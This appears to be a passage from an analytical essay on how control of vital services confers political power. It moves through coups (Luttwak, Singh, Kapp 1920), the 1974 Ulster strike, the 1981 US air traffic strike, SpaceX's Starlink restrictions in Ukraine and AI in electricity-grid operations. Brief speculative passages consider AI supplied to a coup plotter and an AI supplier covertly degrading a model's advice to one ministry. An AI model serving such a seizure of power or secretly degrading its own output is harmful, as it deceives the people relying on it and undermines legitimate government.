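Later writers on coups care more about communications than about gasworks. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968) defines a coup as the infiltration of a small but critical part of the state, which the plotters then use to remove the government's control over the rest. Luttwak thinks this can work because a modern bureaucracy behaves much like a machine. Officials act on orders that arrive through the usual channels, and few check who now runs the ministry. Plotters therefore need to cut the government off from troops who might rescue it and control the news coming out of the capital. Luttwak advises them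 to occupy only the broadcasting station most associated with the government and disable the others, because every extra building ties up men.

Naunihal Singh explains in *Seizing Power* (2014) why a broadcast can decide a coup even if it persuades nobody. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. An officer may dislike the plotters, but he fears civil war and being on the losing side, so he joins whichever side he thinks his fellow officers will join. When the plotters speak on national radio, every officer learns that they hold the station and knows that the others have heard it too. The coup then looks certain to succeed, so officers join it and help it succeed.

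Singh's figures for the second half of the twentieth century fit this account. Coups by the most senior officers, who can shape expectations through meetings and the chain of command, succeeded about two-thirds of the time, compared with less than a third for coups from the lowest ranks. Senior officers also have more troops and better information, so the figures alone do not prove that expectations caused the difference.

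The Soviet coup of August 1991, which Singh also examines, is a better test because the plotters had nearly everything else. They included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had taken over state television. On the first evening, however, journalists made a report of Boris Yeltsin defying the plotters from the top of a tank, and an executive let it run on the main news programme. Soldiers all over the country could see that the plotters did not control the broadcaster, and the coup collapsed two days later.

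### Berlin, March 1920

In Berlin on 13 March 1920, troops under General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied the government quarter, which Malaparte says rebels should not do, and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor. The army's senior commanders would not order their men to fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected ministers fled to Dresden and then to Stuttgart. A call for a general strike went out under the names of the president and the Social Democratic ministers. The trade unions organised the strike, and about 12 million people stopped work.

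Malaparte's chapter *Wolfgang Kapp* describes Berlin without light, trains, bread or newspapers. Many government clerks refused to recognise Kapp. His engineers failed to restart the technical services, and his troops only caused bloodshed when they tried to force strikers back to work. This is a literary account, and it gives the chancellor, Gustav Bauer, credit that belongs largely to the unions, but its outline is sound. The officials' refusal also hurt Kapp in small ways. For example, the central bank would not pay out money on his signature. He gave up on 17 March, after four days.

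Kapp had enough soldiers to guard every power plant in Berlin, but they could not have run the turbines, and the engineers he sent achieved nothing. Malaparte's own evidence therefore gives only weak support to his conclusion that Kapp's fatal mistake was forgetting to seize the main power plants and railway stations.

The strike brought down Kapp's government in four days, but the unions could not use it to determine what the next government did. After Kapp had gone, they kept the strike going for several more days and demanded a say in choosing the new government, punishment for the plotters and public ownership of the mines. Gustav Noske, the defence minister, had to resign, and Bauer soon followed, but most of the unions' other demands were not met. In April the army crushed an armed workers' rising in the Ruhr, and in June the parties that had founded the republic lost their majority.

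### Northern Ireland, May 1974

On 1 January 1974 Protestant unionists and Catholic nationalists began sharing power in a new Northern Ireland executive. The Sunningdale Agreement also provided for a Council of Ireland to link the region with the Republic, which many unionists saw as a step towards a united Ireland. In the British general election that February, unionists opposed to the agreement won 11 of the region's 12 seats and 51% of its vote, according to History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike*. Unionists who supported it won 13%.

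The Ulster Workers' Council, a new body of loyalist trade unionists with paramilitary backing, wanted fresh elections to the regional Assembly. It called a strike on 14 May, after the Assembly had rejected a motion against power-sharing by 44 votes to 28. Melaugh, in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, gives a day-by-day chronology:

- **15 May:** Many people go to work as normal. Power cuts begin, in rotation and for four hours at a time, and some factories have to send their workers home. Loyalists block roads with hijacked vehicles.
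- **18 May:** Ministers learn that the army cannot run the power stations on its own.
- **19 May:** The British government declares a state of emergency.
- **20 May:** Electricity output falls to about a third of normal. Another 500 troops arrive.
- **21 May:** The head of Britain's trade union federation leads a march back to work. About 200 people join it.
- **22 May:** The executive offers to postpone parts of the agreement until 1977 and to shrink the Council of Ireland. The strikers refuse.
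- **27 May:** The army takes over 21 petrol stations. The strikers announce that the Ballylumford power station will close at midnight and that the army will have to supply bread and milk.
- **28 May:** The British minister responsible, Merlyn Rees, refuses to meet the strikers. Brian Faulkner, who heads the executive, resigns with his unionist colleagues, and the executive falls. The strike ends the next day.

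The strike worked because of power cuts. Few workers joined it on the first morning, but the cuts closed factories whose workers had turned up. John Hume (1974), the commerce minister, told the Assembly on 21 May that the grid was now in two parts, each with one working power station. Ballylumford served the east, and Coolkeeragh served the west with a single generating set that had mechanical trouble. Either part could collapse at any moment. The strikers also wanted to avoid a collapse, and according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike*, they reached an agreement with the electricity service that kept Ballylumford from shutting down entirely.

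The army could have put soldiers into the stations, but it had too few people who knew how to run them. By most accounts it needed the stations' own engineers and control-room staff, who would not work alongside troops. According to Melaugh's chronology, many power-station technicians and managers had opposed the strike, but this did the government little good. Phoenix reports in *Debate raged on how to handle strikers* that about 40% of the staff at Coolkeeragh, most of them Catholic, were still coming to work. However, Hume had been told that Ballylumford, the larger station, would close completely if they were allowed to carry on, so the strikers could use it to neutralise Coolkeeragh.

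For two weeks they also did some governing. They published lists of essential services, issued permits for petrol, set shops' opening hours and ordered pubs to close. Hume said they had stopped all oil deliveries except those to hospitals. They had the power to direct others, though it rested partly on roadblocks and intimidation and would have been much weaker if they had controlled only electricity.

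The strikers never got the elections they had demanded. The British government refused to negotiate throughout, suspended the Assembly and ruled the region from London. In 1975 it held elections to a convention on the region's future. The strikers' political allies won a majority and asked for a return to unionist majority rule, which the government rejected. In May 1977 loyalist leaders called another strike, with majority rule among their demands. The Ballylumford power station was as important as it had been three years earlier, but this time its workers did not support the cause and would not join, and the strike failed within two weeks.

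### United States, August 1981

Air traffic controllers take years to train and their mistakes can kill hundreds of people, so they should have been even harder to replace than power-station workers. On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 of the roughly 17,000 controllers employed by the US government walked out, demanding higher pay, a shorter week and earlier retirement. Their union's leaders had accepted a package in June, but its members had rejected it. President Ronald Reagan said the union was asking for $681 million, 17 times the cost of that package. Federal law prohibited the strike. Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return, and when most stayed out he dismissed 11,345.

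The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employed the controllers, had been preparing for a strike for more than a year. It staffed control rooms with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers. Many of the supervisors were former controllers. The agency also reduced the workload by limiting traffic at the busiest airports and leaving more space between aircraft. Airlines cancelled about 7,000 flights on the first day, roughly half the normal number, but within weeks they were running about three-quarters of their schedules. The FAA expected to rebuild its workforce in two years, but it took closer to ten.

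The case shows that a service can have two replacement times. The government restored a reduced service within days but took about a decade to restore a fully staffed one. The shorter time mattered more in the dispute, because once most passengers could fly, the union had little left to threaten. The government dealt with overtime, delays and training for years afterwards, but by then the strikers had lost their jobs and the union had lost its legal right to represent anyone.

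The controllers were also isolated. Airline pilots kept flying, and their union's leaders said the system was safe. Canadian controllers refused to handle American flights for about two days, then gave up. In polls, most Americans supported Reagan. Courts fined the union heavily, and a few of its local leaders went to jail.

### Why some succeeded and others failed

It helped the US government in 1981 that thousands of people outside the strike had the same skill as the air traffic controllers. In Northern Ireland the nearest equivalent was the engineers and managers, and the army could not use them. The strikers' level of skill does not explain the results, since the controllers were at least as skilled as the power-station workers and still lost.

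It also helped that air traffic is easy to reduce. An airport with half its flights is still useful, and few people die because a flight is cancelled. A power grid has to match supply to demand every second, and hospitals, water pumps and petrol stations all depend on it. Northern Ireland's grid kept running on a third of its normal output, but with constant power cuts and a real risk of collapse.

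Public support mattered partly because it made force less effective. When British troops cleared a barricade in Northern Ireland, another often went up soon afterwards because people in the neighbourhood wanted it there. American marshals met no similar resistance when they arrested a union official. In Berlin, Kapp had soldiers but little other support.

The strikes that succeeded differed most clearly from those that failed in what the strikers demanded. Kapp and Faulkner could meet the main demand on them by resigning. Demands that required a government to do something, such as nationalising mines, holding elections or finding $681 million, mostly failed. Strikers who control a vital service seem much better at removing a government than at making one carry out their policy, which fits the distinction between the power to stop and the power to direct.

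The governments that fell in these cases may also have fallen because they were weak. All of them were new. Kerensky's was eight months old, the Northern Irish executive five months and Kapp's four days. The executive had no army and depended on London for force. The established governments in London and Washington refused to give in, and both survived. Four famous cases cannot show whether the aim of the action or the weakness of the government mattered more, but they give little support to the idea that a stoppage alone could bring down a strong state.

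### When a machine does the work

One reason governments like automation is that machines cannot join a union. Early in 1982, a few months after dismissing its controllers, the FAA published a plan to modernise air traffic control with computers that would let each controller handle more aircraft. IBM won the contract for the main system in 1988. The FAA abandoned much of the project in 1994, after spending about $2.6 billion, a large part of it wasted. None of this was AI in the modern sense, and IBM never threatened to stop anything. But after freeing itself from the union, the FAA had come to depend on a single supplier that was also hard to replace.

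If an AI system worked well, people would also lose the manual skills needed to replace it. The supervisors who kept aircraft flying in 1981 had spent years as controllers. After twenty years of automated traffic control, nobody would have that experience unless the state had paid people to practise the job.

An operator could also cut a service more selectively than strikers can. The Ulster strikers wanted to hurt the government without blacking out hospitals, and they needed an agreement with the electricity service to keep the system from failing. Where the equipment allows it, someone controlling the software could cut power to ministries and leave homes connected. That would make a threat easier to believe, because the operator would lose less public sympathy by carrying it out. But a selective cut would also do less damage, and a government can tolerate a blackout in its ministries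 for longer than one in hospitals.

Kapp might also have failed to get money from an automated central bank, because software that pays only on an authorised signature would have rejected his demand and threats would not have worked on it. But human clerks can refuse even when the signature is genuine. If Kapp had obtained valid credentials, an automated bank would probably have paid him at once, unless its developers had trained or programmed it to recognise a coup. Plotters would therefore need the people who issue credentials more than they would need the bank building.

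Automation could also change the coordination game that Singh describes, in which officers hesitate because they do not know what other officers will do. Copies of one AI model tend to respond alike, so a plotter who controlled an automated force would not need a broadcast to win it over. Human soldiers would still watch to see who was winning, but they might see only what an automated broadcaster showed them. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters lost control of the evening news because people at the television station could choose what to air.

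## Communications: Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

SpaceX, Elon Musk's American rocket company, can decide who has satellite internet in Ukraine by changing settings on its own computers, whereas the Ulster strikers needed roadblocks to decide who could buy petrol. Its Starlink network became the Ukrainian army's main communications system soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Kuragina (2026), in *Tethered to Starlink*, counts about 47,000 terminals in the country by December 2023 and about 200,000 by the autumn of 2025. Units use them to talk between command posts, watch live drone video and aim artillery. One artilleryman said live video let his unit open fire within three to five minutes of starting to look for a target.

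### How SpaceX decides who gets service

A Starlink terminal is a small antenna that exchanges signals with satellites a few hundred kilometres up. SpaceX divides the ground into hexagonal cells and can switch service on or off in each one. Every terminal has its own identity and account, so the company can connect one and refuse another beside it. The network also tracks each terminal's location, so it can calculate the terminal's speed and drop the connection above a chosen limit. With these three controls, SpaceX can keep a field hospital online while disconnecting a drone flying overhead.

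None of this requires AI. To enforce a speed limit, for instance, software only has to compare a measured speed with a maximum that a person chose. Software can also fail by accident, as it did in July 2025, when a fault took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours. A Ukrainian drone commander reported that the whole front had lost service.

SpaceX also sells Starshield, a service with stronger encryption that runs over the same satellites. Its customers are governments, above all the Pentagon. Only a few thousand terminals in Ukraine use it, but they include those on many of the army's fastest drones.

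### Kherson and Crimea, September 2022

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were advancing on Kherson, a southern city that Russia had occupied since March. According to a Reuters investigation from July 2025, Musk told a SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson, and staff switched off at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian troops lost their connections, and long-range artillery units had trouble aiming. A Ukrainian military official and a military adviser told Reuters that, as a result, Ukrainian troops failed to surround Russian forces at Beryslav, a town east of Kherson. Ukraine retook both places that November.

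SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which part was wrong. Reuters relied on three unnamed people who knew of the order, and they believed Musk had feared that a Ukrainian advance might provoke a Russian nuclear strike. The outage seems well supported, but its effect at Beryslav is less certain, because encirclements fail for many reasons and the people who blame Starlink are on the side whose attempt failed.

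People often confuse this episode with another from the same month, when Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to the waters around Crimea so that drone boats could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Musk refused. He has said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. There was no existing coverage there to switch off, and Walter Isaacson later corrected the claim in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had done so. Ukraine still attacked Sevastopol with drone boats in October.

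The Kherson order was the more serious use of power because the troops near Beryslav had planned around a connection that disappeared during the operation, whereas an army that has never had a service plans without it. In both cases, a businessman with no public office made a military decision. Reuters reported that he did not tell the Ukrainians about the Kherson order in advance.

### The Pentagon becomes a customer

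SpaceX soon tried to limit its role in the fighting. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was restricting the control of attack drones through Starlink. That June the Pentagon agreed to buy service for 400 to 500 terminals in Ukraine, under a contract that the New York Times reported let it decide where they would work. According to Kuragina, news emerged in December 2024 of a contract to move another 2,500 terminals to Starshield. American officials thus gained a formal say over a small but important part of the service.

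In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators, who wanted access to Ukraine's minerals, had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Kyiv did not agree. Musk denied the report. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement at the end of April, on better terms than Washington had first offered. If the threat was real, the operator's home government was using Starlink to try to extract a concession. It is hard to say how much the threat contributed to the agreement, since the United States also supplied weapons and intelligence and had suspended both for about a week in March.

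### February 2026: a list of approved terminals

Russian units also used Starlink. They bought terminals abroad, registered them to front men in other countries, and by late 2025 were fitting them to drones that Ukraine could not easily jam. The Insider (2026) describes what followed. On 27 January 2026 a drone that Russian forces had reportedly guided over Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. By 31 January, terminals moving faster than 90 km/h were losing their signal. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX would disconnect all others in the country. Soldiers registered theirs through the army's battlefield management system, and civilians through public service centres or a government website.

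Russian troops felt the effect quickly. A prominent Russian war correspondent wrote that control over parts of the front had gone back to its 2022 level, and some units returned to radios and field telephones. A Russian deputy defence minister said the loss had not affected the drone forces, but pro-war bloggers in Russia dismissed the claim.

Ukraine then began its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. Calculations based on data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, show that Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, though a more cautious estimate is 49. NATO officials directly credited the loss of Starlink for the gains, but Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area, and nobody has separated the effects of the two.

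The fall in clashes after 1 February is also weaker evidence than it looks, because that day's count was unusually high. Ukraine's general staff counted 338 clashes that day and no more than 200 a day in the following week, but the average for January and February was around 180.

This was a clear use of the power to direct, because SpaceX chose which side in a war could use its network. It did so with the Ukrainian government, and Ukrainian officials decided whose terminals went on the list. This gave Ukraine some control over a system it neither owned nor ran.

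The speed limit meant to counter Russian drones had a drawback for Ukraine that became clear only later. It also covered Ukraine's own commercial terminals, so the country's fast drones, its best, depended on Starshield, which was exempt from the limit.

### October 2026: a speed limit on Ukrainian drones

Over the summer of 2026 Ukraine built up a fleet of drones that fly 50 to 200 km to hit lorries, fuel trains and air defences in occupied territory. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) cites a Kyiv Post correspondent's report that the drones had cut road deliveries of fuel there by 60%. The drones fly at around 320 km/h, but overnight on 13–14 October, Starshield links began to drop out at about half that speed.

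According to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026), several missions failed, and a commander supplied video of two drones that lost their connection as they climbed. Oko Hora, a Ukrainian group of military analysts, recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment that day than the previous month's daily average. A single day's count can be low by chance, but the pilots' accounts are consistent with a real drop. One commander reported losing more than $1 million worth of drones in the first night.

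The limit also weakened air defence. Russia had started to attack Ukrainian cities with jet-powered drones, and Ukraine's newest interceptors used satellite links to chase them. Those links must work at 450 km/h or more, according to Ukrainian sources cited by TechRadar. The limit had little effect on stationary terminals or on short-range drones, which mostly use radio.

The limit changed several times. Meduza (2026) reports that it fell sharply on the second day and rose again on the third. However, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, quotes a Ukrainian defence ministry source who gave the original figure for the second day too.

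| Date in 2026 | Speed above which Starshield links failed | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | About 160 km/h | Ukraine, including occupied areas |
| 15 October | 60–80 km/h (Meduza) or 160 km/h (defence ministry source) | The same |
| 24 October | No limit found; links stable above 400 km/h | The same |
| About 10 November | 161 km/h | The front line and occupied areas |
| 27 November | 161 km/h | Occupied areas; normal service over land that Kyiv holds |

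### Who gave the order

In the Reuters story, two American officials and one Western official said that the order came from inside the White House. They said Pentagon leaders had received a message that Ukraine's Starlink service needed to be slowed, but did not name the sender. A senior American official replied that the president had made no such request, which leaves open whether one of his staff did.

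The following week the Wall Street Journal, citing officials and others, reported that Musk had ordered the limit himself, in a story carried by the Hindustan Times as *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*. The Journal's sources disagreed about whether he had discussed it with President Trump first. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also attributes the decision to Musk, and adds that he had spoken with officials several times beforehand to find out what the president thought.

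No one publicly took responsibility. Musk wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits on Starshield. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon had issued no directive and that Starlink could enforce its own terms of service. Trump said he did not know who was responsible but would like to find out.

The Reuters and Journal accounts may describe two steps of one decision, since someone in the White House could have asked for a slowdown and Musk could have ordered it. The best clue to who controlled the setting is a Journal report, cited in IBTimes UK's *'He Put It Back'*, that Trump telephoned Musk on 21 October and urged him to lift the restrictions. If the Pentagon had controlled the setting, Trump could have told Hegseth to change it. But Musk apparently complied, and the Ukrainian defence ministry recorded normal speeds three days after the call.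 John Cornyn, a Republican senator quoted in Antena 3's *WSJ*, doubted that Musk would have acted at all without at least the White House's tacit consent.

The most likely explanation is that SpaceX changed the setting on Musk's instruction and he expected the administration to approve. The company's records could settle the question. Channel 24's *Зеленский не всегда говорит правду* (2026) reports that American senators have demanded the records of every change to the Ukrainian service since 1 September.

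### The limit returns over occupied territory

Normal service lasted about two weeks. On 12 November President Volodymyr Zelensky said the limit was back, this time at 161 km/h (100 mph), along the front line and over Russian-held territory. SpaceX told Ukraine's defence ministry that it was imposing no restrictions and that the problem was technical. Zelensky answered that his forces tested the connection in different directions every day and always got the same result, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*.

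In late November military sources told The Kyiv Independent that drones were losing their Starlink connection above a round number of miles an hour, but not over land that Kyiv controls. A fault would be unlikely to follow that pattern, and one source called it a political decision. But pilots quoted in Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal story, sometimes reached 200 km/h over occupied areas and at other times lost the link at low speed. They can still hit lorries, but slower drones are easier to shoot down, so each target now takes more of them.

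Musk then said, on 18 November, that Ukraine was not talking about Starshield but wanted to use commercial Starlink for attacks, and that SpaceX had refused this since the start of the war (The Straits Times, *Musk accuses Ukraine’s Zelensky of lying about Starlink*). On 2 December Secretary of State Marco Rubio similarly described Starlink as a commercial service that was working normally, and Starshield as a defence system under American control whose contracts for Ukraine had not yet taken effect (Militarnyi, *Rubio*, 2026). Ukraine's foreign minister said the same day that speed limits remained.

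These statements are hard to reconcile with the Starshield contracts that journalists reported in 2023 and 2024, or with Musk's claim in October that the American government set the limits. Who is responsible depends on which service the drones use. Washington has the formal authority to set their top speed if they use Starshield, but SpaceX has it if they use commercial Starlink, and Musk has said that SpaceX refuses to support attacks.

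Ukraine's allies were also unsure. Voice of America's *Рубіо* reports that on 1 December a NATO official said it was very difficult to establish where the decisions were made and who was responsible for them. This confusion helps whoever made the decisions, because Ukraine cannot bargain with an operator that denies having done anything, and American voters and legislators do not know whom to blame.

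### What a replacement would take

On 24 October Musk said that Ukraine's front line would collapse immediately without Starlink. Russia's experience in February is some evidence against this, since its army lost the network within days and its front held. But Russia had relied on Starlink much less, and its own satellite internet, though slow and expensive, kept working. Losing Starlink would probably hurt Ukraine far more, even if "immediately" is too strong.

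For now Ukrainian units have partial substitutes. They can steer drones over mobile phone networks, which reach only some areas and are easier to jam. They can also relay radio signals from drone to drone, but the equipment is expensive and the video often arrives late. HiSKY, an Israeli satellite company, offers a link that works even inside Russia, and Mint reports that Ukraine used it for some of the weapons in an attack on the bridge to Crimea. The link needs specialists during each mission, so it suits a few valuable strikes better than the dozens Ukraine flies in a day. Many Ukrainian drones would also have to go back to the factory before they could use another network.

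A full replacement is years away. OneWeb, the largest European network of this type, has about 650 satellites to Starlink's many thousands, and OneWeb's terminals cost more. It also relies on SpaceX to launch its satellites, with 32 new ones listed for 30 November in a headline in SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026). The European Union does not expect its own planned network, IRIS², until 2029. Amazon is also building a network, but as an American company it would answer to the same government as SpaceX.

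Ukraine, like the American aviation authorities in 1981, has two replacement times. It can get a reduced service running within days or weeks, but it needs at least three years for anything like the original. A reduced service helps Ukraine less than it helped the Americans, because some military tasks fail entirely when performance drops, as when an interceptor is too slow to catch a jet.

Kuragina considers a mix of communication channels and more autonomous drones the most realistic way out of dependence on Starlink. The drones would involve AI. A drone that recognises its target with onboard software needs no satellite link for the last part of its flight, so nobody can interfere with that part by restricting the link. Ukraine would then depend on the software's developer, but less than it depends on Starlink, because a copy already on the drone keeps working if the developer stops sending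 updates. Ukraine would also have to trust the drone to tell an army lorry from a civilian one with no pilot watching.

### Whose power it was by 2026

SpaceX's settings affected which missions Ukrainian forces could fly, where they could fly them, and how many drones they lost. There is much less evidence that the settings changed what the Ukrainian government wanted. The October limit came four days after Trump publicly demanded an end to strikes on Russian refineries, and many in Kyiv took it as punishment. Yet neither Starlink nor Starshield works over Russia, so Ukraine already steered its refinery drones by other means. The limit could hurt Ukraine elsewhere but could not stop those strikes. Accounts of the restoration include Trump's call to Musk and protests from American lawmakers, but no Ukrainian promise to spare refineries.

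The operator came closest to directing policy when it chose where the limit applied. Ukraine already could not use Starshield against targets inside Russia. Zelensky objected that similar treatment for the occupied regions meant "partially recognizing the temporarily occupied territories as not ours". Ukraine still claims these regions, but if its drones cannot work properly there, Russia can move troops and supplies more easily, and the claim becomes harder to enforce. Whoever chose that boundary influenced how much of its territory Ukraine may recover, without needing the agreement of Ukrainian ministers.

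Ukraine could not compel SpaceX to do anything. It could complain in public and hope that Americans would act, and in October they did. The United States can compel the company by law and is also Starshield's biggest customer. American influence over SpaceX grew during the war. In 2022, by Reuters' account, Musk cut coverage around Kherson on his own judgment. By October 2026 he was reportedly sounding out officials before he acted, and a call from the president was apparently enough to make him reverse his decision. SpaceX and Washington now shared the power, since SpaceX entered the commands and Washington could usually get them changed if it wanted to. The November limit suggests that it did not always want to. Government orders also interrupted other suppliers' services, Microsoft's in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026.

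An AI supplier could impose similar restrictions by account, region or type of use. A customer with its own copy of a model would be safer than Ukraine, which cannot copy Starlink's satellites. A customer that rents the model would be worse off than Ukraine in one respect, because interference could be harder to detect. Ukraine discovered the speed limit within hours because a drone at 161 km/h either keeps its link or loses it. If a supplier made its model's advice slightly worse for one ministry, the staff would have no such number to check and might blame the mistakes on the model or themselves.

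## Electricity: who can switch the grid, and what AI does there

A SpaceX engineer at a desk in the United States can disconnect a customer in Ukraine. No one can switch off a national electricity grid this way. Thousands of people and devices can each turn off part of it, and many of the devices act before anyone in a control room could notice a problem. Who controls a grid therefore depends a good deal on how fast a problem develops.

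### From forecast to restart

Each day, staff at the grid operator, the organisation that runs the high-voltage lines, forecast how much electricity people will use in each hour of the next day and how much the wind and sun will supply. Mistakes can be serious. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) notes that demand in Texas reached 69 gigawatts (GW) in February 2021, above the forecast extreme winter peak of 67 GW. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

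Wholesale markets then set a provisional schedule for power stations, and the control room checks whether the lines can carry the power. The usual rule is that the grid must survive the sudden loss of any one large line or power station. If a computer check shows that it would not, staff either tell a station to change its output or reroute power by switching lines at a substation. In Texas, software calculates the cheapest safe output for each power station every five minutes and sends out the instructions. This software has given most of the routine orders there for years, though it solves equations that engineers wrote and does not learn.

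Supply also has to match demand from second to second. European grids run at 50 hertz, meaning the current completes 50 cycles a second. If people use more power than the stations produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic controls at power stations respond within seconds. A central controller raises output at selected stations over the next few minutes, and control-room staff then call up slower reserves. If the frequency in continental Europe still drops to 49 hertz, automatic devices start cutting off whole districts.

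Protection relays act faster still, in a fraction of a second and without human approval. A relay measures the current, voltage or frequency at one piece of equipment, such as a transformer, and disconnects that equipment when the reading passes a set limit. In practice, the engineer who chose the limit, perhaps years earlier, decides when the equipment is disconnected.

Restarting a dead grid is slow, and people do most of the work. Most power stations need electricity to start, but a few, mainly hydroelectric, can start without it. Crews use these to energise nearby lines and then add customers in small blocks, so that supply and demand stay in balance. They connect the separate powered areas once their frequencies match, and they coordinate much of this by telephone.

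| Who | What they can switch or order | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operator's control room | High-voltage lines, power stations' output, cuts in demand | Minutes |
| Local distribution company | Local lines, and which districts go dark when the grid operator orders cuts | Minutes |
| Power station owner | Its own output, within the grid's rules | Minutes to hours |
| Protection relay | The equipment it guards | Under a second |
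| Manufacturer of solar equipment | Settings and software on the units it can reach online | Varies |
| Government minister | Nothing directly; can declare an emergency and order rationing | Hours |

The grid operator has the power to direct as well as to stop, because it can choose who loses electricity. During the Texas cold spell, the state's grid operator told local utilities how much demand to cut, and the utilities chose the districts. Ministers depend on the people who run the grid and the power stations. In 1974, the British government could not run Northern Ireland's power stations without their staff.

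### Forecasts, advice and control

The oldest and most common use of AI on the grid is forecasting. Kroposki, who directs a power-systems centre at an American national laboratory, says the industry has used AI for decades. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes how machine learning can improve forecasts. Planners use AI too. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, began working with Google in 2025 to speed up the checks it makes before connecting new power stations. The International Energy Agency estimated the same year that sensors and AI could free up as much as 175 GW of capacity on the world's existing lines, but grid operators have achieved only a small part of that.

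A forecast influences how much reserve the control room buys, though it is not a command. A supplier that tampered with one could waste money or leave the grid short. Staff would probably notice soon, because they can compare each forecast with actual use the next day. This makes forecasting safer to outsource than most ministry work, where the right answer may never be known.

AI also advises control-room staff, mostly in trials so far. NREL (since renamed), the laboratory where Kroposki works, developed eGridGPT, a language-model assistant designed to suggest actions to staff and test those actions on a simulated copy of the grid. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of a generative AI program that reads reports of equipment outages. According to ERCOT's paper, machine learning can give its staff real-time recommendations at critical moments. Such help is in demand because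 an ordinary storm can set off more alarms than a person can read. Partly because of this overload, CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, had a working group study AI in control rooms from 2022 to 2024.

Advice can become control without anyone deciding that it should. A grid operator with two minutes to respond to three hundred alarms will tend to accept a recommendation that is usually right. This would give whoever supplies the advice some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, which is effective control over decisions.

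Closed-loop control, in which an AI system acts on the grid without human approval, is rare in high-voltage operations. PNNL, another American national laboratory, has worked on programs that learn emergency control by trial and error, but this is research. In North America, the decisions belong to staff certified by NERC, which sets the grid's reliability rules. An opinion piece on Energy Central argues that this should not change. It contends that nobody can fully audit a large language model or permanently fix a fault in one, so regulators should never treat an AI agent like an employee who has passed a background check. This is a strong argument against giving an agent free command of a substation. But human staff are also hard to audit, and the argument is weaker against an agent limited to actions that a conventional program has already checked.

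Control by machine learning is more common at the edges of the grid. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, uses it to decide when to buy, store and sell power with large batteries. Each battery is small compared with a national grid, but one company's software may run many of them.

AI companies also affect the grid as customers. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led data centres to switch to backup supplies, and about 1.5 GW of demand disappeared almost at once. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) summarises the voluntary guidance that NERC issued in May 2026 for such large users. NERC has seen these users cut their demand, or make it swing, within seconds, which leaves grid staff little or no time to respond. A company that runs several large data centres can therefore disturb a grid without any software in the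 grid's control room.

### Training agents on a simulated grid

The best-known experiments on AI control of a grid come from RTE, which runs France's high-voltage network. In 2019 it started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise its score. They trained their programs on a simulator because, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains, a program cannot learn by making mistakes on a real grid.

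Every five minutes of the simulated day, the agent can change how lines connect at a substation, which sends power along different routes. An overloaded line eventually disconnects, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. In the first competition, an agent scored zero if the network failed, and otherwise scored more for keeping the lines well below their limits.

*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) says that the challenge's organisers were encouraged by AI's successes at Go and poker. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the first network had only 20 lines, 11 points of demand and 5 generators. The winning program first imitated example decisions, then learned to estimate the value of each available action. The 2020 network had 59 lines, 37 points of demand and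 22 generators.

One of the 2020 contests added a simulated opponent that disconnected lines at awkward moments, and another changed the share of renewable power between training and testing. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both with a method that tries many variations of a program and builds on the best. Doing nothing scored 0, and keeping the network running through every test scored at least 80. Baidu's agents scored about 59 against the opponent and about 26 when the power mix differed from their training, so in both contests they let the network fail in some tests.

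RTE then asked for agents that worked more like assistants. In 2021 they also had to warn a human when they expected to fail, and they could not warn all the time. In 2022 the simulated grid ran almost entirely on low-carbon power, and the winners adapted AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. Later papers, such as *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), continue this line of research.

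AI has improved a lot since 2020, so the old scores are weak evidence of what a current system could do. Other differences between the competition and a real grid will matter for longer. A grid failure in France would kill people, not just lower an agent's score. Real measurements are sometimes wrong or missing. And an agent that acts every five minutes could not have stopped the worst European blackout in twenty years, which took less than two minutes.

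### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on a Monday, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity, leaving more than 50 million people without power. Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25.6 GW in Spain and 5.9 GW in Portugal. No AI system caused the blackout, and Spain's government found no sign of a cyberattack.

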